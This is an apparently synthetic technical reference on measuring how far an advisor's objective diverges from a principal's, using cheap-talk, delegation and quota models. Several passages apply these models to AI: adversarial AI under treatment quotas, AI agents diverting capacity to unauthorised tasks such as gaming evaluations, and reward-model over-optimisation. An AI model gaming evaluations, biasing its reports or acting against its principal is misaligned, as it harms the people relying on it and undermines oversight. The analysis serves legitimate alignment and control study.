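# Measuring how far an advisor's objective diverges from the principal's

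## The advisor, the principal and the payoff curve

An advisor problem arises when a decision affects the payoff of one party, the principal, but another party, the advisor, knows more about the facts on which the decision depends. An investor relies on a financial adviser, a patient on a doctor, and an emergency ward perhaps on an AI system that sorts cases by urgency. Bengt Holmström in the late 1970s, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982, developed the standard mathematical models of this problem, and economists have recently begun to apply them to AI systems whose objectives may differ from those of their users. The practical question is how much the principal loses as the advisor's objective diverges from the principal's own.

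In the basic model, a state ω represents whatever the principal does not know. It follows a distribution known to both sides, and the advisor observes its value. Someone then takes an action *a*. The principal receives utility *u*(*a*, ω) and the advisor receives *v*(*a*, ω).

*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) models an investor who chooses an amount *a* to invest. The state *x* is the ideal amount, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The investor's utility is −(*a* − *x*)², so the loss grows with the square of the error. The adviser earns commission on the money invested and wants the investor to put in slightly more than *x*. His utility is −(*a* − *x* − *b*)², where *b* is the size of the bias. Without advice, the investor's best choice is ½, which gives an expected payoff of −1/12, or about −0.083.

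A payoff curve plots the principal's expected payoff against a measure of the gap between *u* and *v* (*b* is sufficient here). Its shape depends on the measure and on what the principal does with the advisor.

### Three ways of relying on an advisor

Under full delegation, the advisor chooses the action and the principal does not intervene. In Ottaviani's model, the adviser then picks *x* + *b* in every state, so the investor's payoff is −*b*², which falls smoothly from 0 at *b* = 0 to −0.01 at *b* = 0.1.

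In cheap talk, the advisor sends a message that can't be verified and doesn't directly affect either side's payoff, and the principal then chooses the action that looks best given the message. This freedom to correct the advice hurts the principal. If the principal took exact reports at their word, an advisor facing state 0 would report *b* instead and get the action he wants, so the principal has no reason to trust exact reports. In equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing), the advisor can convey only coarse information, such as "low" or "high". At *b* = 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two messages and gives the principal a payoff of about −0.031, roughly three times the loss under delegation.

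Ottaviani shows that in this model delegation beats cheap talk whenever cheap talk conveys any information. But an investor who hears the recommendation *x* + *b* would like to subtract *b* before acting, so delegation works only if she can commit not to. If she can, she does even better by also forbidding any investment above 1 − *b*. For biases up to ½, this cap adds 4*b*³/3 to her payoff, which is very small when *b* is small.

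To work out a cheap-talk equilibrium one has to know the advisor's utility. A principal who does not know it can choose a decision rule for its guarantee, meaning the lowest expected payoff the rule can yield over all the advisor behaviour that the model allows. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, suppose that the advisor reports truthfully with a known probability α and may otherwise send any message whatever. A rule σ, which turns each message into an action, then has the value

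$$V(\sigma) = \alpha \, E[u \mid \text{truthful reports}] + (1-\alpha)\,\inf_{\beta} E[u \mid \text{reports follow } \beta],$$

where β ranges over every possible way of misreporting, and the principal picks the σ with the highest *V*. The best rule, they prove, takes moderate reports at face value and trims extreme ones. If the limit of trust is 80% and the advisor reports a 95% chance that a tumour is malignant, the doctor acts as though the report had been 80%. The worst case in the formula expresses ignorance about what a misaligned advisor would do, and the principal need not believe that anyone is malicious.

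These procedures give curves that measure different things. A delegating investor should expect a payoff of −*b*², whereas *V* is a floor, and the actual payoff may be well above it. The order of the curves can also change with *b*. Delegation is much better at *b* = 0.1, but at *b* = 0.3 it gives −0.09, slightly worse than the −0.083 an investor gets by ignoring the adviser. A claim that the payoff "collapses" at some level of divergence therefore means little unless it specifies how the principal was using the advice.

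### Identical and opposite objectives

The two ends of the scale need care because utility numbers are partly arbitrary. A lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities, and an expected-utility maximiser ranks lotteries by their probability-weighted average utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that preferences over lotteries can be represented by a utility function if they satisfy four consistency axioms. That function is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the preferences it represents. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they assign different numbers to the same temperature.

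The advisor's utility is *v* = *cu* + *d* at the aligned extreme and *v* = −*cu* + *d* at the adversarial extreme, for any positive *c* and any constant *d*. Some models use only these two extremes. In *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026), an AI either maximises the designer's payoff or minimises it.

An advisor can rank all outcomes in the reverse of the principal's order and still agree with the principal about some gambles, so reversed rankings are too weak to define the adversarial extreme. Suppose the principal values outcomes A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0, and the advisor values them at 0, 9 and 10. Their rankings are exactly opposite, but a coin toss between A and C is worth 5 to each of them, so both prefer B to the toss.

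For two players to be completely opposed, they must rank lotteries over outcomes in opposite order, as well as the outcomes themselves. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) proves that if two players with utilities *u* and *v* have opposite preferences over all mixed outcomes, then *v* equals −*u*, up to positive rescaling and a constant. The main argument is that *v* and −*u* represent the same ranking, and any two such representations can differ only in scale and an added constant. Luce and Raiffa relied on the claim in 1957, but a full proof for finite games did not appear until 2009.

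An advisor's behaviour is consistent with even more payoff functions than this. Adding a term to *v* that depends only on the state doesn't change the advisor's choice in any state, because no action can change the term. A financial advisor who is happier when the market is up gives the same advice as an otherwise identical one who is not. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) uses a similar property of games, that adding to a player's payoff any term that depends only on what the other players do doesn't change the equilibria.

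Dropping the terms that do not contain *a* makes the bias in Ottaviani's example easier to interpret. The advisor's utility, −(*a* − *x* − *b*)², expands to −(*a* − *x*)² + 2*ba* plus such terms, so the advisor in effect shares the investor's utility and also collects 2*b* for every unit invested. By the strict definition, an advisor whose utility is *u* plus a state-only term is not at the aligned extreme, since the two parties may disagree about which states they prefer. This difference does not harm the principal, but a measure that counts it will still show a gap.

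### Why raw differences mislead

The obvious way to compare two utility functions is to subtract one from the other, outcome by outcome, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Take the principal above, with utilities of 10, 6 and 0, and compare three advisors:

| Advisor's utility for A, B, C | Ranking of lotteries, compared with the principal's | Raw distance from *u* |
|---|---|---|
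| 1000, 600, 0 | identical | 1,155 |
| 0.01, 0.006, 0 | identical | 11.65 |
| −0.01, −0.006, 0 | opposite | 11.67 |

By this measure, the adversary in the last row is about a hundred times closer to the principal than the perfectly aligned advisor in the first. The last two advisors are only 0.02 apart, yet they have opposite preferences. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes the same objection for reward functions, the numerical scores that define a task for an AI system in reinforcement learning. The problem arises because a tiny multiple of *u* and its negative are both very close to the zero function, which describes an advisor who does not care what happens, so a very small change can reverse every preference.

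The problem calls for a distance that ignores scale and starting point, which mathematicians call a pseudometric. The definition starts from that of a metric, which assigns a distance to every pair of objects. The distance is never negative, it is the same in both directions, a detour through a third object never shortens it, and it is zero exactly when the two objects are the same. A pseudometric also allows a distance of zero between different objects. Difference in age is a pseudometric on people, because two people born at the same moment are at distance zero.

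Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for measuring the distance between reward functions with a pseudometric, because two different functions that rank all courses of action the same way should be at distance zero. They also want a small distance to guarantee small regret, which is the payoff lost compared with the best available choice. They achieve this by standardising the functions before measuring the distance.

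Some divergence measures, such as the probability α in *Robust Trust*, are not distances between utility functions. That probability describes the principal's uncertainty about which advisor they are facing, so it can't be determined by comparing one *u* with one *v*.

### Four things called "abrupt"

People often say that a little misalignment makes things go wrong abruptly. "Abruptly" can describe at least four situations, which differ in how much harm a small error about the advisor would do.

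A jump is a break in the payoff itself. Suppose one fund is worth 5 to an investor and another is worth 1, and the advisor who chooses for her maximizes her payoff plus a commission *c* on the second fund. The advisor switches to the second fund when *c* rises above 4, so the investor's payoff drops from 5 at *c* = 3.99 to 1 at *c* = 4.01.

A steep slope can look like a jump when the commissions tested are far apart. Suppose the gap in value between the two funds varies evenly across clients from 3.9 to 4.1. The average payoff then falls from 5 at *c* = 3.9 to about 3 at *c* = 4 and 1 at *c* = 4.1. Someone who looked only at commissions of 3.5 and 4.5 could not tell this case from the previous one. Steepness also depends on the units of the horizontal axis. Measuring commissions in cents instead of dollars makes the same slope a hundred times gentler, but a jump remains in any units.

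At a kink, the payoff is continuous but its slope changes abruptly. The investor's payoff in Ottaviani's cheap talk model has a kink at *b* = ¼, where informative talk ends. At biases of 0.23, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.26, the payoff is −0.074, −0.078, −0.083 and −0.083, so it falls steadily and then stays flat. Behaviour doesn't jump at the kink because the range of states that the adviser reports as "low" shrinks gradually as the bias rises, covering 2% of states at *b* = 0.24 and none at 0.25.

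The fourth case is the reverse, a sudden change in the best decision rule while the payoff stays continuous. An investor who must either delegate outright or ignore the adviser should switch from delegating to ignoring when *b* passes 1/(2√3), about 0.289. Just below that bias, an investor whose ideal investment is 1 ends up with 1.289; just above it, with 0.5. The expected payoff is −0.083 on both sides, and an investor who went on delegating at *b* = 0.29 would lose less than 0.001. The higher of the two payoffs does have a kink at the switch, so a kink can occur with or without a jump in behaviour. Dworczak and Smolin find a similar switch when the principal has two actions and no private information. Apart from knife-edge cases, the principal then does best to trust every report or none, depending on which side of a threshold α falls.

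### The six measures

Economists and AI researchers have measured the gap between the advisor's and the principal's objectives in six main ways. These measures can be compared by whether they cover both the aligned and the adversarial extremes and by the payoff curves they give.

- A mixing weight, when the advisor maximises a weighted average of the principal's utility and some other one.
- An additive bias, the fixed amount by which the advisor's favourite action exceeds the principal's.
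- The correlation between the two utilities over a reference distribution, which specifies how often each state, action or option counts.
- The angle between the two objectives, written as vectors of rewards.
- The share of states in which the advisor wants the opposite of what the principal wants.
- The probability that the advisor is an outright adversary.

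## Mixing the principal's objective with another one

A mixing weight *t* describes an advisor that maximises *v* = (1 − *t*)*u* + *tw*, where *u* is the principal's utility and *w* is some other objective. The advisor is aligned at *t* = 0 and maximises only *w* at *t* = 1. Fudenberg and Liang propose this measure as an extension of their model of delegation to an AI, which so far covers only the two extremes. The model is simple enough to work out the extension by hand.

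### An AI that is fully aligned or fully adversarial

The principal in the model can be a hospital with a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The hospital knows what share of each group of patients would benefit, but not which patients, whereas the AI may be able to identify them. The hospital therefore sets a quota for each group and lets the AI choose who fills it. A quota is a natural safeguard because the hospital can count how many people the AI treats even when it can't check the AI's reasons.

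In one of Fudenberg and Liang's examples, treatment would benefit 400 of 900 patients, or 4/9 of the group. The quota is also 4/9, and the inputs are unrestricted, so the AI's data may reveal exactly who needs treatment. In that case, an aligned AI treats the right 400 people, for an average payoff of 4/9 per patient in the group. An adversarial AI treats 400 of the 500 who don't need treatment, for a payoff of −4/9. Without a quota, it could treat all 500, for −5/9. A hospital that ignores the AI does best to treat nobody, for a payoff of 0, because treatment harms more of this group than it helps.

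Smaller quotas give results in between. With 200 places, the best case is 2/9 and the worst is −2/9. A graph of best-case payoffs against worst-case payoffs is therefore a straight line with a slope of −1, so each unit of possible gain comes with a unit of possible loss. Fudenberg and Liang prove that the slope is the same whatever share of the group would benefit. If the share is 7/10, the hospital can get 0.4 by treating everyone. A 70% quota raises the best case to 0.7 and lowers the worst to 0.1, because even an adversary would have to give some of the places to people who would benefit.

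How far the hospital should rely on the AI depends on its caution. Suppose it puts a weight η on the worst case and 1 − η on the best. In the 4/9 group, the full quota is then worth

$$(1-\eta)\tfrac{4}{9} - \eta\,\tfrac{4}{9} = \tfrac{4}{9}(1-2\eta).$$

This is positive when η is below ½ and negative above it, so the hospital should switch at ½ from full reliance to none. The weight η describes the hospital's attitude to its own ignorance, not the AI's objective, so it isn't a divergence measure.

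Restricting the AI's data can improve the ratio of possible gain to possible loss. Suppose the data are too coarse to identify any set of patients whose chance of benefiting is below 1/3, and the hospital lowers the quota to 1/6. The best case is then 1/6 and the worst is −1/18, so the possible gain is three times the possible loss. For a hospital with η = 5/8, this arrangement is worth 1/36, whereas the full quota with unrestricted data is worth −1/9.

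Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment as an open question. They suggest modelling it with a convex combination (a weighted average with non-negative weights that sum to one) of the designer's payoff and "some other objective", and they ask whether the straight frontier would then curve. The treatment calculations below follow that suggestion but are this reference's own. They use the group with a success rate of 4/9, a quota of 4/9 and data that reveal need exactly.

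### When the other objective is the exact opposite

The obvious choice for *w* is the adversary's utility, −*u*, because *t* then runs from one extreme to the other. But the mixture simplifies:

$$v = (1-t)u + t(-u) = (1-2t)u.$$

Multiplying a utility function by a positive number changes no preferences, so every AI with *t* below ½ behaves perfectly and the hospital's payoff is 4/9. Every AI with *t* above ½ is a complete adversary, which makes the payoff −4/9. At exactly ½ the AI is indifferent between all choices, so the payoff could be anything in between.

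The scale therefore has infinitely many values of *t* but only three kinds of advisor. An AI with *t* = 0.49 ranks every lottery as the hospital does, just as an AI with *t* = 0 would. Raising *t* from 0 to 0.49 shrinks the factor 1 − 2*t*, but only the factor's sign affects an AI with nothing else to weigh against *u*. The size of the same factor did matter in the hospital's valuation, (4/9)(1 − 2η), which fell linearly, because there it multiplied a payoff rather than a utility function.

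The jump comes from using a parameter that ignores rescaling, so it isn't evidence that real advisors suddenly turn from good to bad as their objectives drift.

### When the other objective is unrelated

Suppose the AI gives weight to a trait that is independent of need, such as how close a patient lives to the hospital. Let *n* be +1 for a patient who needs treatment and −1 for one who doesn't, and let the trait *z* be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The AI gives each patient the score (1 − *t*)*n* + *tz* and treats the 400 patients with the highest scores.

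Scores run from 1 − 2*t* to 1 among patients who need treatment and from −1 to 2*t* − 1 among the others. When *t* is below ½, the two ranges don't overlap, so the AI treats exactly the right people and the payoff is 4/9.

Above ½ the ranges overlap, and the AI passes over some patients in need for others who have more of the trait. Each range has width 2*t*, so the cutoff score *c* that fills the quota satisfies

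$$\frac{4}{9}\cdot\frac{1-c}{2t} + \frac{5}{9}\cdot\frac{2t-1-c}{2t} = \frac{4}{9},$$

which gives *c* = (2*t* − 1)/9. The left side counts the treated patients who need treatment and then those who don't. Subtracting the second term from the first gives the hospital's payoff:

$$\text{payoff} = \frac{1}{81}\left(\frac{40}{t} - 44\right) \quad \text{for } t \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

At *t* = 0.75 the AI treats about 252 people who need treatment and 148 who don't, for a payoff of about 0.115. The payoff reaches zero at *t* = 10/11. At *t* = 1 the AI looks only at the trait, which amounts to choosing patients by lottery, and the payoff is −4/81, or about −0.049. The payoff is negative because the quota requires the hospital to treat 400 people from a group in which treatment does more harm than good.

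The curve has a kink at ½, where the slope changes from 0 to about −2, but it never jumps, and it stays well above the adversarial payoff of −4/9. If the trait is independent of need and *t* is at most 1, patients who need treatment are at least as likely to clear the cutoff as those who don't, whatever the trait's distribution. The AI therefore does at least as well as a lottery. It can do worse only if it actively prefers people who don't need treatment.

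Giving the trait a small weight also removes the jump from the adversarial mixture, though the payoff still falls very steeply. If the AI scores patients by (1 − 2*t*)*n* + 0.01*z*, the payoff is 4/9 until *t* = 0.495, passes through −4/81 at 0.5, and reaches −4/9 at 0.504.

The flat stretch up to ½ owes a lot to the way the example codes need. Patients are either +1 or −1, and a weak taste for the trait can't close the gap between them. If need instead varied evenly from −1 to 1 and the quota were one half, the payoff would be

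$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{12}\left(\frac{t}{1-t}\right)^2 \quad \text{for } t \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The hospital would then lose some payoff at any positive *t*. The loss would be 0.4% of the best payoff at *t* = 0.1, about 4% at 0.25 and a third at 0.5.

A hospital that knows *t* can also do better by changing the quota. In the original group, with *t* = 0.75, the 133 highest scorers all need treatment, and stopping there raises the payoff from 0.115 to 0.148. This bears on Fudenberg and Liang's question about the frontier's curvature. Suppose the hospital's worst case is this partly aligned AI instead of an adversary. Beyond the first 133 places, each extra place adds 1 to the payoff if the AI is aligned. If the AI is partly aligned, the place in effect goes to a random member of the group, which lowers the payoff by 1/9 on average. The frontier is still straight, but its slope is −9 instead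 of −1, and the hospital should use the full quota as long as it puts a weight below 0.9 on the worst case. The frontier would curve if the trait had a bell-shaped distribution, because the proportion of needy patients at the margin would then change gradually as the quota grew.

*Selecting Applicants* (Frankel, 2019) studies a similar model of hiring, in which a manager must hire a fixed share of the applicants and cares about each applicant's quality plus a personal bias for or against them. The firm also sees test results. The acceptance rate should rise with the test score, and rise more steeply if the manager is more biased or less well informed, which leaves the manager less room for judgement. Frankel notes that without test results, the firm could essentially only give the manager full discretion or accept applicants at random. In the treatment example with a fixed quota, full discretion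 is always at least as good as random choice if the other objective is unrelated to need.

### How unrelated is "unrelated"?

The shape of the trait's distribution matters most when places are scarce. With *t* = 0.75 and a trait bounded between −1 and 1, a hospital with room for only ten patients would get ten who need treatment. If the trait were heavy-tailed, occasionally taking enormous values, the top ten would be chosen almost entirely for the trait and would need treatment barely more often than average.

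*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) analyses a score of this kind, true utility plus an error, in the training of language models. If the error is independent of utility and light-tailed, so that extreme errors are very rare, selecting for higher scores keeps raising true utility. But an error can average zero at every level of true utility without being independent of it. If it varies more among middling options, the highest scores can go mostly to middling options with large positive errors rather than to the best options.

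*Catastrophic Goodhart* found light-tailed scores in the reward models it examined, programs that rate a language model's answers during training. Yet Gao and colleagues had earlier found that optimising against small reward models eventually lowered true utility. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that error and utility were dependent, because answers that exploit a flaw in the rating may also have features that people dislike. If that is right, the independent trait is too optimistic a model of an AI trained on a flawed rating, and the payoff could fall below that of a lottery.

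### A weight needs a scale

A mixing weight is meaningful only if the other objective and its units are specified. Suppose the trait runs from −10 to 10 instead of −1 to 1. For an AI with *t* = ½, the trait then counts ten times as much relative to need, although the weight is the same. In general, if the trait runs from −*k* to *k*, the payoff depends only on the ratio *R* = *kt*/(1 − *t*). The payoff is 4/9 when *R* is at most 1, and (40/*R* − 4)/81 when *R* is larger.

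| Weight *t* | Mixed with −*u* | Mixed with a trait from −1 to 1 | Mixed with a trait from −10 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 0.25 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | −0.444 to 0.444 | 0.444 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.444 | 0.115 | −0.033 |
| 0.9 | −0.444 | 0.005 | −0.044 |
| 1 | −0.444 | −0.049 | −0.049 |

Changing the units moves the adversarial jump too. If the opposing objective is −10*u*, the mixture is (1 − 11*t*)*u*, and the AI turns adversarial at *t* = 1/11. Rescaling can put the jump at any point strictly between 0 and 1.

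Decision analysts meet the same problem when they ask people to weigh attributes such as cost and safety. The weight on an attribute should grow with the difference between its best and worst possible outcomes. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments in which people's direct ratings of importance did not change with that difference. If an estimate that an adviser puts "20% weight" on commission comes from a direct rating of this kind, the number may have no definite scale.

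One could fix the scale by convention, but different conventions give different results. In the treatment example, the payoff starts to fall at *t* = 0.5 if need and the trait are scaled to have the same range, but at about 0.37 if they are scaled to have the same standard deviation. Frankel avoids this problem by expressing the manager's bias in the same units as the applicant's quality, so there is no separate weight to interpret.

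Even a small weight on another objective can have a large effect. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent values its firm's profit plus ψ times a score for an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without doing the intended work. Dividing a mixture by 1 − *t* gives the same form, so ψ corresponds to *t*/(1 − *t*). In Pinter's numerical example, the agents may divert nothing when ψ is at most 0.020. Above about 0.0272, a mixing weight of about 2.6%, only a high-diversion equilibrium remains. His equations imply that crossing that threshold makes diversion jump from about 15% of capacity to about 90%, and cuts the output people can expect to keep from about 45% of its level without diversion to about 1%.

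This jump has a different cause from the one in the adversarial mixture. Diversion raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm, and the loss reduces profits but not the agents' scores. Each agent therefore has more reason to divert when the others do, and for ψ between about 0.0167 and 0.0272, low and high diversion are both equilibria. If the risk is held fixed, each weight has only one equilibrium and diversion rises without a jump.

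## Additive bias: an advisor who always wants a little more

An additive bias is the difference between the action the advisor wants and the action the principal wants. The principal wants the action to equal the state ω, and the advisor wants it to equal ω + *b*. Unlike a mixing weight, *b* can be interpreted without first fixing the units of the other objective, because it is in the same units as the action. A financial advisor who wants every client to invest €500 more than is best for that client has a bias of €500.

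Ottaviani's investment example is based on the standard model, in which ω is uniform between 0 and 1 and each party loses the square of the distance between the action and their own ideal action. Losses are payoffs with the sign reversed, so a higher curve is now worse for the principal.

### Why the advice is coarse

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that under standard assumptions, in every cheap talk equilibrium the advisor divides the range of states into intervals and reveals only which interval ω is in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected some incorrect statements in the existence proof, but the theorem still holds.

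We find the intervals by starting with the principal's choice. If she learns only that ω lies between *t*ⱼ₋₁ and *t*ⱼ, every state in between is equally likely, so she picks the midpoint.

Now take an advisor whose state is exactly on the boundary *t*ⱼ. He must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, since otherwise advisors just to one side of the boundary would switch to the other message. His ideal action, *t*ⱼ + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

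$$t_j + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{j-1}+t_j}{2} + \frac{t_j+t_{j+1}}{2}\right).$$

Rearranging gives

$$t_{j+1}-t_j = (t_j - t_{j-1}) + 4b,$$

so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. The extra length is what keeps the advisor honest. He is always tempted to exaggerate, but the higher message is so vague that the principal's response to it would overshoot even his own ideal.

The intervals also have to fit between 0 and 1. If there are *N* of them and the shortest has length ℓ, then

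$$N\ell + 2N(N-1)b = 1,$$

and ℓ is positive only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1. At *b* = 0.05 that allows three intervals, because 12 × 0.05 = 0.6, but not four, because 24 × 0.05 = 1.2. The three have lengths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, and the principal responds to them with actions of 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733.

Within an interval of length ℓ, the average squared distance from the midpoint is ℓ²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so the interval adds ℓ³/12 to the expected loss. The *j*th interval has length 1/*N* + 2*b*(2*j* − *N* − 1), and summing the cubes gives

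$$L = \frac{1}{12N^2} + \frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}.$$

The term 1/(12*N*²) is what the principal would lose with *N* equal intervals. The rest is the cost of making them unequal.

There is an equilibrium for every *N* up to the maximum, including *N* = 1, where the advisor says nothing useful and the principal ignores him. Drawing a payoff curve for cheap talk therefore requires a rule for choosing among equilibria. The usual choice is the equilibrium with the most intervals. Crawford and Sobel show that, under further assumptions, both parties prefer it before the advisor learns the state. A pair in the uninformative equilibrium would lose 1/12 whatever the bias.

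### The shape of the loss

| Bias *b* | Maximum number of messages | Loss with cheap talk | *b*/3 | Loss under full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0167 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0333 | 0.0100 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |

The number of messages falls in steps as the bias rises. Four messages are possible only below *b* = 1/24, three below 1/12 and two below 1/4. At 1/4 and above, the advice is worthless, and the principal loses 1/12, as she would with no advisor.

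The loss has a kink but no jump at each of these thresholds, so there are infinitely many kinks, the last at *b* = ¼. At *b* = 1/12, for example, the slope drops from 0.44 to 0.17, so a little extra bias does less harm just above the threshold than just below it.

At every threshold the loss is exactly *b*/3. Between thresholds it falls below that line by at most 14%, and the gap shrinks as *b* approaches zero. Someone who measured the loss at only a few biases would probably see a straight line that levels off at *b* = ¼, and would miss the steps in behaviour.

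Dilmé (2022), in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, explains where the *b*/3 comes from. For small biases, the interval containing state ω has a squared length of about 8*b*ω. Dividing by 12 and averaging over ω gives *b*/3. The interval lengths are proportional to the square root of *b*, so cutting the bias to a hundredth makes the messages only ten times as precise.

### Advisors who do not play the equilibrium

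The cheap-talk column in the table is a prediction about strategic advisors. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the advisor in the same game, with biases from 0 to 0.12. Each model saw the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and sent one message.

By default, the models added their bias to the state and reported the sum, rather than coarsening their advice. At *b* = 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of ω + *b*. A principal who takes such a report at face value loses *b*², as she would under delegation, but one who knows the models do this can subtract *b* and lose almost nothing. On a scale where 0 means no information and 1 means full revelation, the messages at *b* = 0.12 scored 0.82, compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. These pooled figures exclude one model that often broke the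 required format. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made a negligible difference.

Some of the models could work out the equilibrium, or at least reproduce it. When the prompt gave the equilibrium number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages. The other three reasoning models did so in 20% to 80% of theirs, and the four non-reasoning models almost never did.

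This doesn't prove that the models are honest. The principal in the experiment was a statistical estimate fitted to each model's own messages, so the advisor loses *b*² by revealing everything and more by being vague. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore say that their results can't show what the models would do when vagueness would benefit the advisor. But the experiment does separate the bias from the damage it causes. The same *b* can reduce the principal's payoff by about *b*/3, exactly *b*² or almost nothing, depending on how the advisor communicates and how the principal interprets the advice.

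### Handing over the decision

When the bias is small, the principal loses far less by delegating with no limit on the action, which gives a loss of *b*², than by relying on talk, which gives a loss of *b*/3. At *b* = 0.01, she loses 33 times as much with talk as with delegation. The advisor also does worse with talk, since in equilibrium he loses *b*² more than she does, while under delegation he loses nothing. Both therefore prefer that he make the decision, as long as the bias is small and she can commit to not interfering.

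Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that this holds beyond the uniform example. A principal prefers delegating to communicating as long as the conflict isn't too large relative to her uncertainty about the environment. That uncertainty gives the bias a natural scale. With quadratic losses and a constant bias *b*, her expected loss is *b*² if she delegates and the variance of the state ω if she ignores the advisor, whatever the distribution of ω. Delegating is therefore better than ignoring him exactly when the bias is smaller than the standard deviation of ω, which is 0.289 in the uniform case. A €500 bias is trivial if the right investment could be anything up to €100,000, but serious if it is always within €100 of the same figure.

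Dessein finds that when the principal lets the advisor decide but keeps a veto, the veto usually makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme. It brings back part of the problem with cheap talk, because the advisor again has to consider how she will react to his proposal. In some cases she does best to give control to an intermediary instead.

All of this assumes that the principal knows *b*. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, consider an AI whose bias is uncertain but never negative, with mean *b̄* and variance *s*². Under full delegation the expected loss is *b̄*² + *s*², so variance in the bias adds as much to the loss as an equal amount of squared average bias.

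The principal can also cap the AI's action. If none of the possible biases is too large, they prove that the best cap is

$$1-\sqrt{\bar b^2+s^2},$$

and that she can't improve on it by offering a menu of permissions and letting the AI choose according to its bias. When the bias is known, the loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3, as in Ottaviani's model.

With this cap, uncertainty about the bias can reduce the principal's loss. She loses 0.0747 if the bias is known to be 0.4, but 0.0726 if it is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5, because the cap restrains the AI more when its bias is larger. Under full delegation, uncertainty raises her loss from 0.16 to 0.17. A curve drawn against average bias alone therefore omits the effect of uncertainty, and whether it overstates or understates the loss depends on how the principal uses the AI.

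### Why bias never reaches the adversarial extreme

The advisor in effect shares the principal's utility and also receives 2*b* for every unit of *a*. Raising *b* makes that reward more important but never reverses the sign of the principal's utility, so the advisor never becomes the principal's opposite. In the limit, he wants *a* to be as high as possible, whatever the state.

With unlimited actions, the loss from delegating to either kind of advisor has no upper bound, so the difference is hard to see. Suppose instead that the action must lie between 0 and 1. The biased advisor then picks ω + *b*, or 1 if that would be too high, and the principal loses

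$$b^2 - \tfrac{2}{3}b^3 \quad \text{for } b \le 1.$$

The loss rises smoothly to 1/3 at *b* = 1 and stays there, because from that point on he picks 1 in every state. An adversary picks whichever end of the range is further from ω, and costs the principal

$$2\int_{1/2}^{1}\omega^2\,d\omega = \frac{7}{12}.$$

In states below ½, both advisors choose 1. In states above ½, the adversary switches to 0, while the biased advisor still chooses 1, which is now the better endpoint.

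Delegating to an extremely biased advisor gives an expected loss of 1/3, which is twice the loss from choosing an action at random (1/6) and four times the loss from always choosing ½ (1/12). This is only four sevenths of the way from perfect delegation to the worst case, and no value of *b* gives a larger loss.

Under cheap talk, an adversary does the principal no more harm than an advisor with a large enough bias. She is free to ignore either one's messages, so the worst either can do is make them worthless. Her loss is 1/12 with an adversary or with any advisor whose bias is ¼ or more.

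### A bias of zero with a real conflict

An additive bias measures only the difference between the two parties' favourite actions, but they can agree on those and still disagree about which mistakes are worse. In *Skewed Information Transmission* (Dilmé 2018), both parties want the action to equal ω in every state, so the bias is zero, but they weigh overshooting and undershooting differently. Suppose the principal loses 1 per unit of error in either direction, while the advisor loses 1 per unit of undershooting but only ½ per unit of overshooting.

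If the advisor sees ω exactly, there is no problem. He can report it, and she can act on the report.

Now let the advisor's observation be slightly noisy, so that the true state is equally likely to be anywhere within ε of what he sees. Given an observation *s*, the principal would want the action *s*, but the advisor wants *s* + ε/3 because he would rather err on the high side. If ε is tiny, so is this disagreement, and under the quadratic model communication should be nearly perfect.

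It isn't, however small the noise. At the boundary between two intervals, the advisor is indifferent when the upper action is twice as far away as the lower one, because he loses half as much from overshooting as from undershooting by the same distance. Each interval must therefore be about twice as long as the one below it, except for intervals that are very short relative to the noise. The top interval takes up roughly half of all states or more, however many intervals there are.

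In the most informative case, the lengths are close to ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and the principal's average error is about 1/12. Without any advice it would be ¼, so about a third of the error remains. Without noise, the best equilibrium has an error of zero. The payoff in the best equilibrium therefore drops abruptly as soon as there is any noise, even though the gap between the two ideal actions changes smoothly.

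The quadratic model avoids this because its intervals grow by a fixed amount, 4*b*, and a small *b* leaves room for many short ones. If each interval is instead twice as long as the one before, only those near the bottom can be short. Dilmé finds the same coarseness when the advisor sees the state perfectly but also has a small additive bias. He suggests that the gap between ideal actions may be the wrong measure of misalignment in such settings. He adds that a prime minister might do better with ministers who want different policies but fear the same kinds of error than with ministers who want the same policies but fear different kinds.

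I think the measure deserves a partial defence here.

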